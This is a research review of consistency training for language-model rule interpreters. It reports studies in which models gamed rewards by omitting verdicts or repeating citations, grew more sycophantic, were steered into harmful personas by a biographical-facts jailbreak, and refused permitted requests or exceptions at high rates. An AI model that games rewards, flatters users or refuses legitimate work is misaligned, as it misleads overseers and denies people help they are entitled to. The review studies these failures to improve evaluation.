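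Irpan and colleagues' choice of training data probably explains part of the over-refusal. They kept only examples in which the model refused the clean request and complied with the jailbroken one. Every target in the jailbreak data was therefore a refusal, and a model that refused everything would have matched them all. The anchor rules out a constant answer only when the saved answers differ from case to case. Irpan and colleagues expected that adding harmless requests to the training data would address the over-refusal, but they did not test this. They also note that they picked settings by a combined score, and that some other settings gave up less helpfulness for smaller safety gains.

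Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe if its clean answers were unsafe, and they removed such examples. This filter is harder to apply to rules. A developer can fairly easily check whether a model refused to explain how to make a drug, but checking whether a clean verdict on "serious risk" was correct requires the answer key that the developer lacks.

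### When the original answers are already flawed

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested what happens without that protection. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to create 108 models, each with one of four deliberate faults. They then applied a consistency method to each model and measured how often its fault appeared before and after.

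Five of the seven methods had the model produce its own training answers. One chose the most confident of three answers, another chose among answers generated by different procedures, and a third kept answers that agreed across formats. The other two had the model revise or grade its own work. The remaining two of the seven methods were BCT and ACT.

The table shows how the faults changed. The "runs improved" column combines all methods, and the last two columns give the average change in the fault rate, in percentage points.

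| Fault | Runs improved | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment: broad bad behaviour learned from narrow harmful data | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation: relying on an irrelevant cue | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The effects of the other five methods were generally smaller. For example, having the model revise its own draft raised sycophancy by an average of 7.8 points, and having it grade its own answers raised it by 6.0. Results varied so much from run to run that standard deviations often exceeded the averages, so Africa and Mani rely mainly on the share of runs that improved. The increase in sycophancy was statistically significant by that measure under ACT but not under BCT.

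The sycophancy models most closely resemble a rule interpreter that always gives the same answer. Africa and Mani trained them on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. Always saying "yes, that's correct" fit those examples perfectly. When users later proposed wrong answers, the models often confirmed those too, and consistency training usually made this more common.

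This seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who used BCT and ACT to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models answered clean prompts before training. Irpan's models usually gave sound answers, while the flawed models' answers often contained the fault, so training copied it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because in the example pair that Africa and Mani publish, the clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no user opinion for the model to agree with.

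They also looked for a general cause of the fault. Suppose a method generates k answers and keeps the one with the highest score s, such as the model's confidence. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. If η rises with s, choosing the top answer makes the fault more common, and more so as k grows. If η falls with s, choosing the top answer makes the fault rarer. Developers can therefore measure, before training, whether the answers a method prefers show the fault more often than the ones it rejects.

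In most of the flawed models, though, η was nearly flat, varying by less than 10 points. Keeping a single answer with no selection also reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among several. Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the effect to distributional shift rather than selection, meaning that the answers the model trained on differed as a whole from its usual output, whichever answer the method picked.

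In a control run, Africa and Mani trained models on one answer per prompt, generated by taking the most likely token at each step, without scoring or selecting answers. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, whereas it rose by 4.2 points when the method chose the most confident answer. The increase in sycophancy therefore seems to require some step that selects or polishes answers.

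They argue that the two faults respond differently because sycophancy is coherent and reward hacking is brittle. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacks took many forms. They also compared the training answers that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts, and found about ten times more divergence for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because it measures how two models differ, not how one model's behaviour changes when the prompt does.

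If the account is right, literalism will probably behave more like sycophancy than reward hacking, because it is one simple policy that works the same way under every wording. Africa and Mani did not test this, and their flawed models are artificial.

Two further results make it harder to predict what consistency training would do to a commercial model. On average, it left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.2 points) in Llama models already trained to follow instructions, as most deployed rule interpreters would be, but raised it by 19.8 points in the untuned versions. Instruction tuning made little difference to the other faults, however. In single runs on 70-billion-parameter models, which Africa and Mani treat as exploratory, the pattern partly reversed, with reward hacking becoming more common.

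Consistency training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, a side effect that the fault-specific tests would have missed. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures this compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs.

### Learning to ignore context

A model can also give consistent answers by ignoring more of the prompt than it should. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied an attack in which a user lists harmless-looking facts about a person, such as a birthplace, a diet and a hobby, until the model starts to answer as that person. With 32 facts, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model adopted the identity of harmful figures 93% of the time and that of benign figures 97%.

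They trained the model with BCT, ACT and two new methods that, like ACT, work on internal states. One of the new methods, MLP consistency training (MLPCT), matches activity inside the model's feed-forward layers. The altered prompts contained facts about Adolf Hitler, and the targets were what the model produced without any facts. They tested the trained models on 44 figures, 43 of whom had not appeared in training.

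BCT and MLPCT both reduced identity adoption to zero for all 44, but they differed on the benign figures. An AI judge scored the model's answers to two ethical questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer answers. When the prompt contained facts about people such as Marie Curie or Nelson Mandela, the average score was 90 before training, 100 after BCT and 60 after MLPCT. In a summary of the work, Gautam and colleagues say the MLPCT model lost the ability to "engage constructively with biographical context", even for harmless people.

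The score is weak evidence for that description. The ethical questions are about what the model would do as ruler of the world, or whether it would choose absolute power over the lives of 100 strangers, and it can answer both without using the biography. A direct test would use a question that the biography answers, such as where the person was born. The BCT model might also do badly on that test, since its targets came from prompts with no biography. The MLPCT model did score exactly 60 for each of the 20 benign figures, which suggests some kind of stock response.

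Training could teach a rule interpreter to ignore the facts that decide a case. Suppose a developer automatically generates altered versions of Case 1, and one adds "A manager had approved the transfer in writing." The saved answer to the clean prompt is "violation", so BCT would train the model to answer "violation" here too. The developer would have mistaken a should-change edit for a should-not-change edit, and the training loss would fall as the model learned to disregard approval. A manager's approval should change the verdict, but in a prompt it can look very similar to a manager's opinion, which should not.

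The training can also affect situations where the right response is different. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to keep a model calm after users had repeatedly rejected its answers. Signs of frustration nearly disappeared, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They attribute this to the model learning to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which helps with an impatient user but not with a dangerous request.

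### Where agreement and accuracy rose together

Other results are more encouraging. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, trained models that look up documents before answering. Their answers can be inconsistent because a reworded question can retrieve different documents, or because the model can respond differently to the same ones. On the TriviaQA question set, an AI judge scored the consistency of Llama 3.1 8B's answers at 77.8 out of 100, and at 88.5 when every wording of a question came with the same documents.

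The training method has the model write g answers to each of n wordings. Each answer earns its average similarity to the answers given under the other wordings:

r(i, j) = (1/((n − 1)g)) · Σ sim(o(i, j), o(u, k)), summed over all wordings u other than i and all answers k,

where o(i, j) is the jth answer to wording i. Similarity here is mainly a matter of shared words and phrases. GRPO then reinforces the answers to each wording that score above the average for that wording.

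The formula, applied to verdicts, shows how rewarding agreement can spread a correct answer from one wording to another. Suppose again that a model correctly finds a violation in Case 1 with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under the other, and let similarity be 1 for matching verdicts and 0 otherwise. Under the uncertain wording, "violation" earns 0.9 on average and "no violation" earns 0.1, so training pushes strongly towards "violation". Under the confident wording, both verdicts earn 0.5 on average, so there is no average push either way at first. The model therefore finds a violation more often under the uncertain wording, and its average accuracy rises above the initial 0.7. If the model were confident in the wrong verdict, the same process would spread the error.

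The Capital One and Maryland team report that consistency improved across six question sets and two model families, while accuracy stayed the same or rose. For questions with short factual answers, they added a reward for matching the correct answer, so the training resembled the combined loss in the X-ray study. For questions that need an answer of several sentences, they trained without using correct answers and still report better consistency with no drop in accuracy.

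Those long-answer runs are the best evidence here that agreement can help without labels, but their results may not carry over to verdicts. A model that answers yes or no can become perfectly consistent by changing a single word, while a model that writes a paragraph has to find text that fits many different questions. The retrieved documents also keep the answer tied to the subject. The team recognises that a model could be "consistent yet unhelpful" by repeating a generic answer, and a reward based on shared wording would give that answer the maximum score.

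Work on robots suggests that labels can improve stability even without training directly for agreement. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested reward models that score a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5 based on a video. They kept the video fixed and reworded the task, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The benchmark contains 2,390 videos and 21,673 paraphrases. A model's scores for a video are contradictory if one wording produces a failing score (1 or 2) and another produces a passing score (4 or 5).

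| Model | Self-contradiction | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B, trained on labelled robot videos | 3.4% | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.1% | 0.68 |

These figures are for paraphrases that only replaced words with synonyms. RoboReward-8B was the most accurate model and tied with a smaller version of itself as the most stable. Jeung and colleagues attribute this to its training on videos with human-checked scores. The model has an advantage on this test because the team that trained it also created the collection that Jeung and colleagues took their videos from.

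Of the two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself far less often than Gemini 3 Flash, but its scores were further from the correct ones.

Stability still had practical value. When Jeung and colleagues had models pick the best of several robot attempts, the models that contradicted themselves less chose better attempts, even among models with similar average error. A model whose scores depend on the wording can rank a poor attempt above a good one for reasons unrelated to the robot.

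### What separates collapse from improvement

The X-ray study gives the clearest comparison because it changed only the correctness term and kept the model and consistency loss the same. The model collapsed without that term, but became more consistent with little loss of accuracy when it was included. Saved answers from the original model can also help prevent collapse without labels, provided they differ across cases. When all the saved answers were refusals, Gemini became more likely to refuse harmless requests too.

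Both safeguards miss some errors. Labels penalise mistakes only on labelled cases. If a company labelled a thousand ordinary transfers of customer records and no emergencies, the literalist would get every one right and incur no penalty under the combined loss. Saved answers preserve any mistakes the original model made on the clean prompt.

Without labels, the outcome depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Training for agreement helps when a model answers correctly under most wordings and errs under a few, as with the uncertain wording of Case 1, or when an irrelevant opinion sways it from an answer it would otherwise get right. It does harm when the error is the stable part of the model's behaviour, as in the models that had learned to confirm every answer. A low flip rate before training is therefore ambiguous. The model may already be making the same mistakes under every wording,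 and consistency training cannot correct those.

The developer also has to identify correctly which edits should not change the verdict, which is easy for "I like answer A" but harder for a sentence about approval or urgency.

None of these experiments varied all of these conditions in one model, and the long-answer results show that a model can avoid collapse without labels or saved answers. But an interpreter that gives one-word verdicts and is trained only on agreement between wordings is much more like the X-ray model that learned to answer "Yes" than like a system that writes paragraphs from retrieved documents.

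## Legal training runs that ended in non-answers and repeated citations

In two experiments that used GRPO to train models on legal tasks, one model raised its reward by mostly not giving a verdict, and the other by citing the same statutes repeatedly. Neither experiment used a consistency reward, so they are indirect evidence. But in both, the reward could rise without the verdicts improving, which is also true of a consistency reward.

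### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The questions came from 16 tasks, such as deciding whether evidence is hearsay. They instructed the model to end every response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

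The reward ignored that line. For each response it was

r = 1.0 · c + 0.7 · j + 0.3 · w,

where c, j and w are the numbers of citations, legal terms and words. Each is measured in standard deviations from the original model's average, up to a limit of three in either direction. Sahoo and Shenk then tested the model on 320 new questions.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
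| Accuracy on all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with a properly formatted answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Missing answers count as wrong and account for the whole fall in accuracy, since 0.109 × 0.657 is about 0.072. Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks and reached zero on nine.

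The model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose, but this is weak evidence that it had kept its legal ability, because the figure is based on about 35 answers and has a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, though the 20.0% comes from only five answers, one of them correct.

### Was it optimal not to answer?

Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that never answering is the optimal response to this kind of reward. The proof assumes that the model can write equally long, citation-heavy text whether or not it ends with an answer. A model that never answers then earns at least as much as any model with the same average number of citations, legal terms and words, and it earns more than a model that sometimes gives a bare "Answer: Yes".

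In the first part of this result, two models with the same average features earn the same reward, whether or not they answer. The second part is about length, because a long essay that ends in an answer also beats a bare "Answer: Yes". Adding the answer line to an essay makes it two words longer. One standard deviation of length was about 67 words, so those two words would add about 0.009 to the reward. The proposition therefore shows that a model can leave out the answer without losing reward, but not that it gains by doing so.

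A limit on response length probably made the difference. The model could write at most 256 tokens, or about 193 words, but the length reward kept rising up to about 308 words, so stopping early to give an answer meant losing some of that reward. Average length rose from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 over the second half, and ended at exactly 256. The instructions put the answer last, so a response that ran into the limit would be cut off before the answer was complete.

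The model may therefore have learned to avoid committing itself, or it may have reached its output limit before it could answer. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot distinguish between these explanations, but that testing the trained model with a higher limit would. They also trained only one model, once, with one set of weights.

Suggested remedies include putting the answer first, ending the length reward below the token limit and penalising a missing answer. A reward for correctness is another possibility. Any positive amount would favour adding a correct answer to an existing essay. But a bare correct answer scores about −1.1 on the original reward, compared with an average of about 1.0 in the second half of training, so the correctness reward would have to exceed about 2 before a short correct answer could compete with a long non-answer.

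### Citing the same statute again

The second experiment rewarded the model for correct results throughout. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on Chinese court cases to identify the relevant statutes and predict outcomes such as charges and fines. They first fine-tuned it on worked examples, then used GRPO with rewards tied to those tasks and one auxiliary reward for authentic citations.

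The auxiliary reward is the share of statute citations in the model's reasoning that are genuine. For each citation, software finds the real statute with the most similar text and checks that the name, number and quoted wording match. The reward is

R = (genuine citations) / (all citations),

or zero if the model cites nothing. It measures whether the cited law exists, but not whether it is relevant to the case, and it counts every mention separately.

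A model can raise its share of real citations without removing any false ones. Suppose a response cites one real statute and one invented one, and earns a reward of 0.5. If it repeats the real citation nine more times, the reward rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in a controlled comparison. The "law score" below measures how well the model applied statutory provisions.

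| Measure | Before GRPO | Auxiliary reward always on | Auxiliary reward on a schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary reward | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.761 |
| Law score | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.681 |
| Citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 | 4.27 |
| Mentions of each correct and relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 | 1.48 |

A rough calculation suggests that repetition explains most of the increase in the share of genuine citations. Before GRPO, about 1.5 of the 3.18 citations in an average response were not genuine. If that number had stayed the same while the total rose to 12.46, the genuine share would have been about 0.88. It was actually 0.934, so the model probably also made somewhat fewer false citations.

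The law score didn't collapse, presumably because the model still earned rewards for correct results, but those rewards didn't prevent the padding. A developer of a rule interpreter could therefore add a consistency reward to a correctness reward, see the consistency score rise, and learn very little about how the model reads rules.

The schedule in the last column of the table works as follows:

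1. Turn on one auxiliary reward, alongside the rewards for correct results.
2. Test the model at regular intervals on a separate development set, and record the best score so far.
3. If the best score has improved by less than a set amount over the last four tests, turn the auxiliary reward off.
4. Return the model to its best saved version, then start the next auxiliary reward.

With this schedule, the model cited statutes only slightly more often than before GRPO, and its law score was a little higher. Across the full benchmark, the average score was 0.7786 with six auxiliary rewards used in turn, 0.7671 with all six on throughout, and 0.7684 with none. The differences are small, but they suggest that keeping auxiliary rewards on permanently gave no benefit.

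The schedule depends on correct answers for the development set, so a developer who chose a consistency reward because labels were scarce would still need some labels to decide when to turn the reward off. Those labels would also have to include exceptions.

### Counting refusals in a consistency score

Sahoo and Shenk's reward did not depend on the verdict, so omitting the verdict carried no penalty. A consistency reward compares verdicts, so whether it penalizes refusal depends on how the developer scores a pair in which one or both are missing.

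Suppose four interpreters judge ten cases under the customer-records rule, with each case worded two ways. The first always gives a verdict, and its verdicts on the two wordings match in eight cases. The second gives matching verdicts in six cases and conflicting verdicts in one. It refuses to judge either wording of two more cases and one wording of the last. The third gives matching verdicts in one case and refuses to judge the other nine in either wording. The fourth refuses to judge any case.

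| Interpreter | Two refusals agree | Any refusal is a disagreement | Drop pairs with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 8/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Refuses some | 8/10 | 6/10 | 6/7 |
| Answers one case | 10/10 | 1/10 | 1/1 |
| Refuses everything | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/0 |

Blanket refusal gets full marks if two refusals count as agreement, and zero if they count as disagreement. If the developer drops pairs with a refusal, the score for blanket refusal is undefined and depends on how the software handles an empty set, while an interpreter that refuses nine cases out of ten scores a perfect 1/1. Dropping these pairs also puts the second interpreter ahead of the first, 0.86 to 0.80, despite its giving fewer matching verdicts.

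If the developer leaves refused samples out of the group in GRPO, training neither reinforces nor discourages them directly. The danger comes when the developer later compares several trained versions and keeps the one with the highest score.

Counting refusals as disagreement prevents blanket refusal, but a model then gets no reward for declining a case that nobody could decide. It would score higher by guessing, as long as it guessed the same way twice. None of the three conventions lowers the score of a model that always answers "violation".

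Published evaluations use several of these conventions. *JudgeSense* drops comparisons in which the judge refused, and notes that a judge refusing everything would score 1.0 if refusal were a third label. It also reports a second score that counts refusals as disagreement. The choice hardly matters for most of its 25 judges, which refused nothing. But on one task, choosing the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19, Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the time and gave unusable output another 22.4% of the time, so its agreement score on that task covers only about half of its attempts.

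*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, also excludes refusals. As a check, it replaces each missing answer with the most common answer to that item. In a consistency score, this would turn many refusals into matches. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) instead scores refusals to persuade as zero, because this describes the model as people would encounter it, while excluding refusals describes the model only when it does the task.

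A score can also miss refusals because it measures only content. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) tested four AI judges of social bias on a model's refusals. Two of the judges flagged most responses of any kind as biased. The other two rarely flagged refusals. One flagged 14% and 9% of them in two datasets, and the other flagged 2% and none. A model that declined to discuss one group more often than another could therefore look unbiased.

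### How often models refuse when they follow policies

Recently measured refusal rates range from a few per cent to 100%, depending on the request. The low rates come from Rhodes and Singer (2026), who tested in *BMMS* whether models obey written obligations taken from regulations and from AI companies' own published specifications. Their compliance score excludes tests that the model declines, so a model could raise its score by refusing selectively. On OpenAI's specification, GPT-4o declined 3.3% of tests and two Claude models declined 3.7% and 4.6%.

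Rhodes and Singer then recalculated the scores with every refusal counted as a violation. This lowered the models' scores by between 1.3 and 2.9 percentage points and left their order unchanged, so refusal explains little of the difference between these models. Models may refuse more often in practice than in the tests, however, because the tests omit 88 rules that would have required asking for prohibited content.

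The rates were much higher in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026), which used requests that look harmful. Mittal asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to state their own safety rules in 45 categories, then scored how often their behaviour matched those rules. The last column gives refusals on OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal with requests that seem toxic but aren't.

| Model | Self-consistency | OR-Bench requests refused |
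|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.245 | 30% |

The most consistent model refused every request, but four models are too few to establish a pattern, and DeepSeek combined frequent refusal with low consistency. More importantly, the scoring did not penalize models for refusing too much. Mittal recorded 14,072 violations of the models' stated rules, and none came from OR-Bench or from the other test that includes harmless requests. Mittal also gives two sizes for the OR-Bench set, 1,319 and 1,974 prompts, which leaves some doubt about whether all of them were harmless.

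The self-consistency score also drops categories in which a model stated no testable rule. o4-mini had 13 of these out of 45, often because it replied that it couldn't share its policy. Counting those 13 as zero would lower its score from 0.80 to 0.57 and remove most of its lead over GPT-4.1, which scored 0.545.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) comes closest to covering the exceptions that matter for rule interpretation. It tested 18 model configurations on requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests. In 57.5% of cases, they addressed the reason for not applying the rule but still declined to help. An employee who asked how to send the allergy record without approval might get a reply that acknowledged the emergency and then refused. Some of these refusals are debatable,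 since people disagree about which rules are unjust.

All of these studies measure whether a model will help with a request or follow an instruction. A request to judge someone else's conduct is less likely to look dangerous, so rule interpreters could refuse less often.

### When a verdict would hide an open question

Some refusals are correct. Suppose an employee sent a customer's record to a clinic without approval, and the description doesn't mention the customer's condition. The verdict under the customer-records rule depends on whether delay would have put the customer at serious risk, so the stated facts don't establish whether there was a violation. A good answer would name the missing fact. If the tester then adds that the customer was unconscious, a faithful interpreter should give a verdict, but a model that refuses everything will still refuse.

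The rule can also be unsettled even when the facts are complete. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines "ambiguity collapse" as a model settling on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the people who would normally debate its meaning. The definition covers both terms with several distinct meanings, such as "harmful", and terms with one meaning but no clear boundary, such as "tall". "Serious risk" arguably has both problems, because it could cover financial as well as physical danger, and neither kind of danger has an exact threshold.

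Forcing a model to answer yes or no can hide the fact that a case is borderline. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts", which state law prohibited. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a classic borderline case, but a yes or no answer doesn't show anyone reading the list that the case was close. They similarly criticize Judge Newsom for asking a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". His question assumes that the term has one, even though the lawsuit arose because the term had several plausible readings.

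Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore see conflicting verdicts between models as a possible sign that a rule leaves a real choice open, whereas He and colleagues treat them mainly as a problem to reduce. If every model agreed, the choice would still be there but would be harder to notice.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues rely more on examples than on measured harm, and they accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. A company eventually has to decide whether to discipline the employee, but it can send a disputed case to someone with the authority to settle it who can explain the decision.

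Inconsistent verdicts can help to find cases where a policy is unclear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. When the verdicts conflict, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. Consistency training could disable this system, because a model trained to agree with itself might give the same verdict under every paraphrase of "serious risk". The case would then no longer reach the policy's writers, even though the policy would be as unclear as before.

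A fairer score would treat justified and unjustified refusals differently. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), a study of questions with conflicting evidence, excludes correct refusals when scoring the content of answers but scores mistaken refusals as zero. *RefusalBench* (2025) also gives zero for refusing an answerable question, and separately measures whether the model recognises when it should refuse.

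Suppose one of the two cases that the second interpreter refused under both wordings really lacked a necessary fact. This approach would exclude that pair from the total, and the interpreter would score 6/9. Somebody has to label which cases are answerable, but when the problem is a missing fact, this is easier than labelling verdicts. A lawyer can see that a description omits the customer's condition without deciding how much risk is serious. Labelling is harder when the rule itself is unsettled, since lawyers may also disagree about whether the case is answerable.

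### Coverage and error

Without such labels, a developer can still report coverage, the share of cases the model answers, alongside error, the share of those answers that are wrong. Overall accuracy is coverage × (1 − error). Suppose an interpreter is right on 95% of 70 routine cases and 60% of 30 difficult ones. If it answers all 100, its coverage is 100% and its error is 15.5%. If it refuses the difficult cases, coverage falls to 70% and error to 5%. If it instead refuses 30 cases at random, coverage also falls to 70%, but error stays at about 15.5%. Comparing error at the same coverage shows whether a model is refusing the cases it is more likely to get wrong.

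In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, the share of questions the model answered fell from 90.0% to 10.9% after training, while its error rate on answered questions fell from 44.4% to 34.3%. The error rate leaves out the questions the model stopped answering, and part of the apparent improvement came from a change in which questions it still answered. After training, 18 of its 35 answers came from just two of the 16 tasks. With the original model's results weighted to match this new mix of tasks, its error rate would have been about 41.5%.

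An overall coverage figure can also hide which cases the interpreter refuses. If emergencies make up 2% of a company's cases, the interpreter could refuse all of them and still have 98% coverage. The developer would need to measure coverage separately for cases that might involve an exception.

A developer using a consistency reward can track coverage throughout training without the labelled cases needed to measure error. Tracking coverage would reveal a sharp fall like the one in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment.

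## Literal reading in models and in people rewarded for agreeing

A literalist interpreter gives a verdict in every case, so a developer who tracks coverage will see nothing wrong with it, and paraphrase tests miss it too. To detect it, a developer needs cases in which a rule's wording and its purpose support different verdicts. Researchers who study how people understand rules have used such cases for years, and have recently given them to language models.

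### Separating letter from purpose

One standard example is a rule against wearing shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) describes four visitors who test the rule.

| Visitor | Breaks the text? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Walks in wearing dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Walks in barefoot with clean feet | No | No |
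| Walks in wearing brand-new shoes | Yes | No |
| Walks in barefoot with very dirty feet | No | Yes |

Almost everyone will agree about the boots and the clean feet, so we learn little from those cases about how someone reads a rule. A reader who goes by the text will say that the new shoes break the rule and the dirty feet don't, while a reader who goes by the purpose will say the opposite.

Experimenters often ask how strongly the reader agrees, from 1 to 7, that the visitor broke the rule. If b, c, n and d are the average ratings for the boots, the clean feet, the new shoes and the dirty feet, then

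text effect = ½ · [(b − d) + (n − c)]

purpose effect = ½ · [(b − n) + (d − c)].

A strict literalist gives 7 to both visitors in shoes and 1 to both barefoot visitors, which makes the text effect 6 and the purpose effect 0. Someone who rates the boots 7, the new shoes 5, the dirty feet 3 and the clean feet 1 has a text effect of 4 and a purpose effect of 2.

If the customer-records rule is meant to protect customers' privacy, its text and purpose can also conflict. An employee who sends a customer a copy of her own record, at her request but without written approval, breaks the text but harms nobody's privacy. If a careless manager gives written approval to post records on a public website, the employee who posts them obeys the text but defeats the purpose. Lawyers could disagree about both cases, which are harder than the hospital emergency, where the rule itself contains the exception.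 Without an answer key, researchers compare models with people, which measures how closely a model resembles people rather than how faithfully it reads the rule. Nunes and colleagues similarly argue that matching people is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a rule.

### Requests for an exception

The clearest evidence that models are rigid comes from *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026). The researchers gave ten scenarios to 303 people in the United States and to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each scenario states a policy, describes a request that goes against it, and asks for a yes or no. The scenarios include returning a damaged shirt, accepting a late paper, admitting a student below a test-score cutoff, and running a red light to help someone.

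Every scenario has six versions. In some scenarios, the size of the breach varies. For example, a pizza chain delivers only within 10 miles, and the customer lives anywhere from 10.01 to 25 miles away. In other scenarios, the reason varies. The airline customer wants to fly home early to say goodbye to his father, who is leaving for a vacation in one version and for a hospice in another. Each person saw one randomly chosen version of each scenario, so about 50 people judged each of the 60 versions.

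| Request | Share of people who granted it |
|---|---|
| Buy flour at $10.01 when the friend's limit was $10 | 92.3% |
| Run a red light to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps to a family $1 over the income limit | 79.1% |
| Take back a shirt that arrived torn | 72.7% |
| Deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the radius | 59.6% |
| Deliver a pizza 15 miles outside the radius | 9.4% |

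For most of these requests, the models refused almost every time. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations, and less often than Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. GPT-4o's refusal rate differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 37.4.

People's refusals fell as the breach got smaller or the reason got more serious, while the models' mostly stayed high. The human trend is smooth partly because DiSorbo and colleagues reordered the six versions afterwards so that human refusals always fell from first to last. In the admissions scenario, for instance, people refused a student with a score of 690 more often than one with 490. But the planned and final orders had a correlation of 0.77, so the trend doesn't come only from the sorting.

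DiSorbo and colleagues sent up to 1,000 requests per combination to a model, with its randomness set to zero where they could. A thousand nearly identical answers from one model carry much less information than answers from a thousand people. But the difference in refusal rates is far too large to depend on the sample size.

Prompting did little to close the gap. DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to use a consequentialist framework, which judges an act by its outcomes, and asked again about the flour that cost one cent too much. It still refused, saying the friend might be upset. It also refused when told to use deontology and virtue ethics, giving a new reason each time. When GPT-4o mini was made to reason through the policy and the exception step by step, its average distance from people fell only from 45.3 to 40.6 points.

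### Training on people's verdicts and reasons

Supervised fine-tuning worked much better. DiSorbo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the participants' answers, one scenario at a time. They trained some versions on the yes or no alone and others on the yes or no followed by the participant's explanation, about 18 words in all. The table gives the average distance from people's refusal rates, in percentage points.

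| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Verdicts only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Verdicts and explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Verdicts and explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations made a large difference for GPT-4o, even though it had only 50 of them per scenario, compared with 303 bare verdicts. Gemini had 303 of each and did slightly better with the verdicts. The evidence that a model has to learn reasons as well as verdicts therefore rests on GPT-4o, whose results cover fewer scenarios. OpenAI's platform rejected many of its training files as possible violations of usage policies, and accepted four scenarios with verdicts only and five with explanations.

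The last row is the most interesting for a developer of a rule interpreter, because a model that had learned from people's reasons about flour also became more like people when it judged air tickets and late papers. Oddly, Gemini did better on new scenarios than on the ones it had trained on. If DiSorbo and colleagues pooled the refusal rates of their ten Gemini versions before comparing them with people's, opposite errors would have cancelled out, which may partly explain this result.

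A model could also reduce its distance from people by refusing less often in every case, regardless of whether the pizza had to travel 10.01 miles or 25. To check this, DiSorbo and colleagues shuffled the six versions into all 720 possible orders and recalculated the distance each time. The real order fit better than the shuffled ones, so the fine-tuned models had learned something about which exceptions people allow. In this report's terms, they had gained some sensitivity, measured against people's opinions instead of correct verdicts.

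These training data preserve disagreement between people, which a consistency reward would remove from the model's answers. A model that approved the 10.01-mile order 59.6% of the time, as people did, would give the same answer on two separate tries only about 52% of the time. The reward would push it towards a single answer, and in a case this close that answer could easily be to refuse the order.

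### Models that do weigh purpose

Nunes and colleagues reached a more favourable view of models. They used four rules: no shoes inside, no dogs in the restaurant, no vehicles in the park and no shooting wild animals. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) rated cases of all four kinds from the shoe table. Half of the material came from a published study. The rest was new, and the experimenters collected all the answers before it could have appeared in the models' training data.

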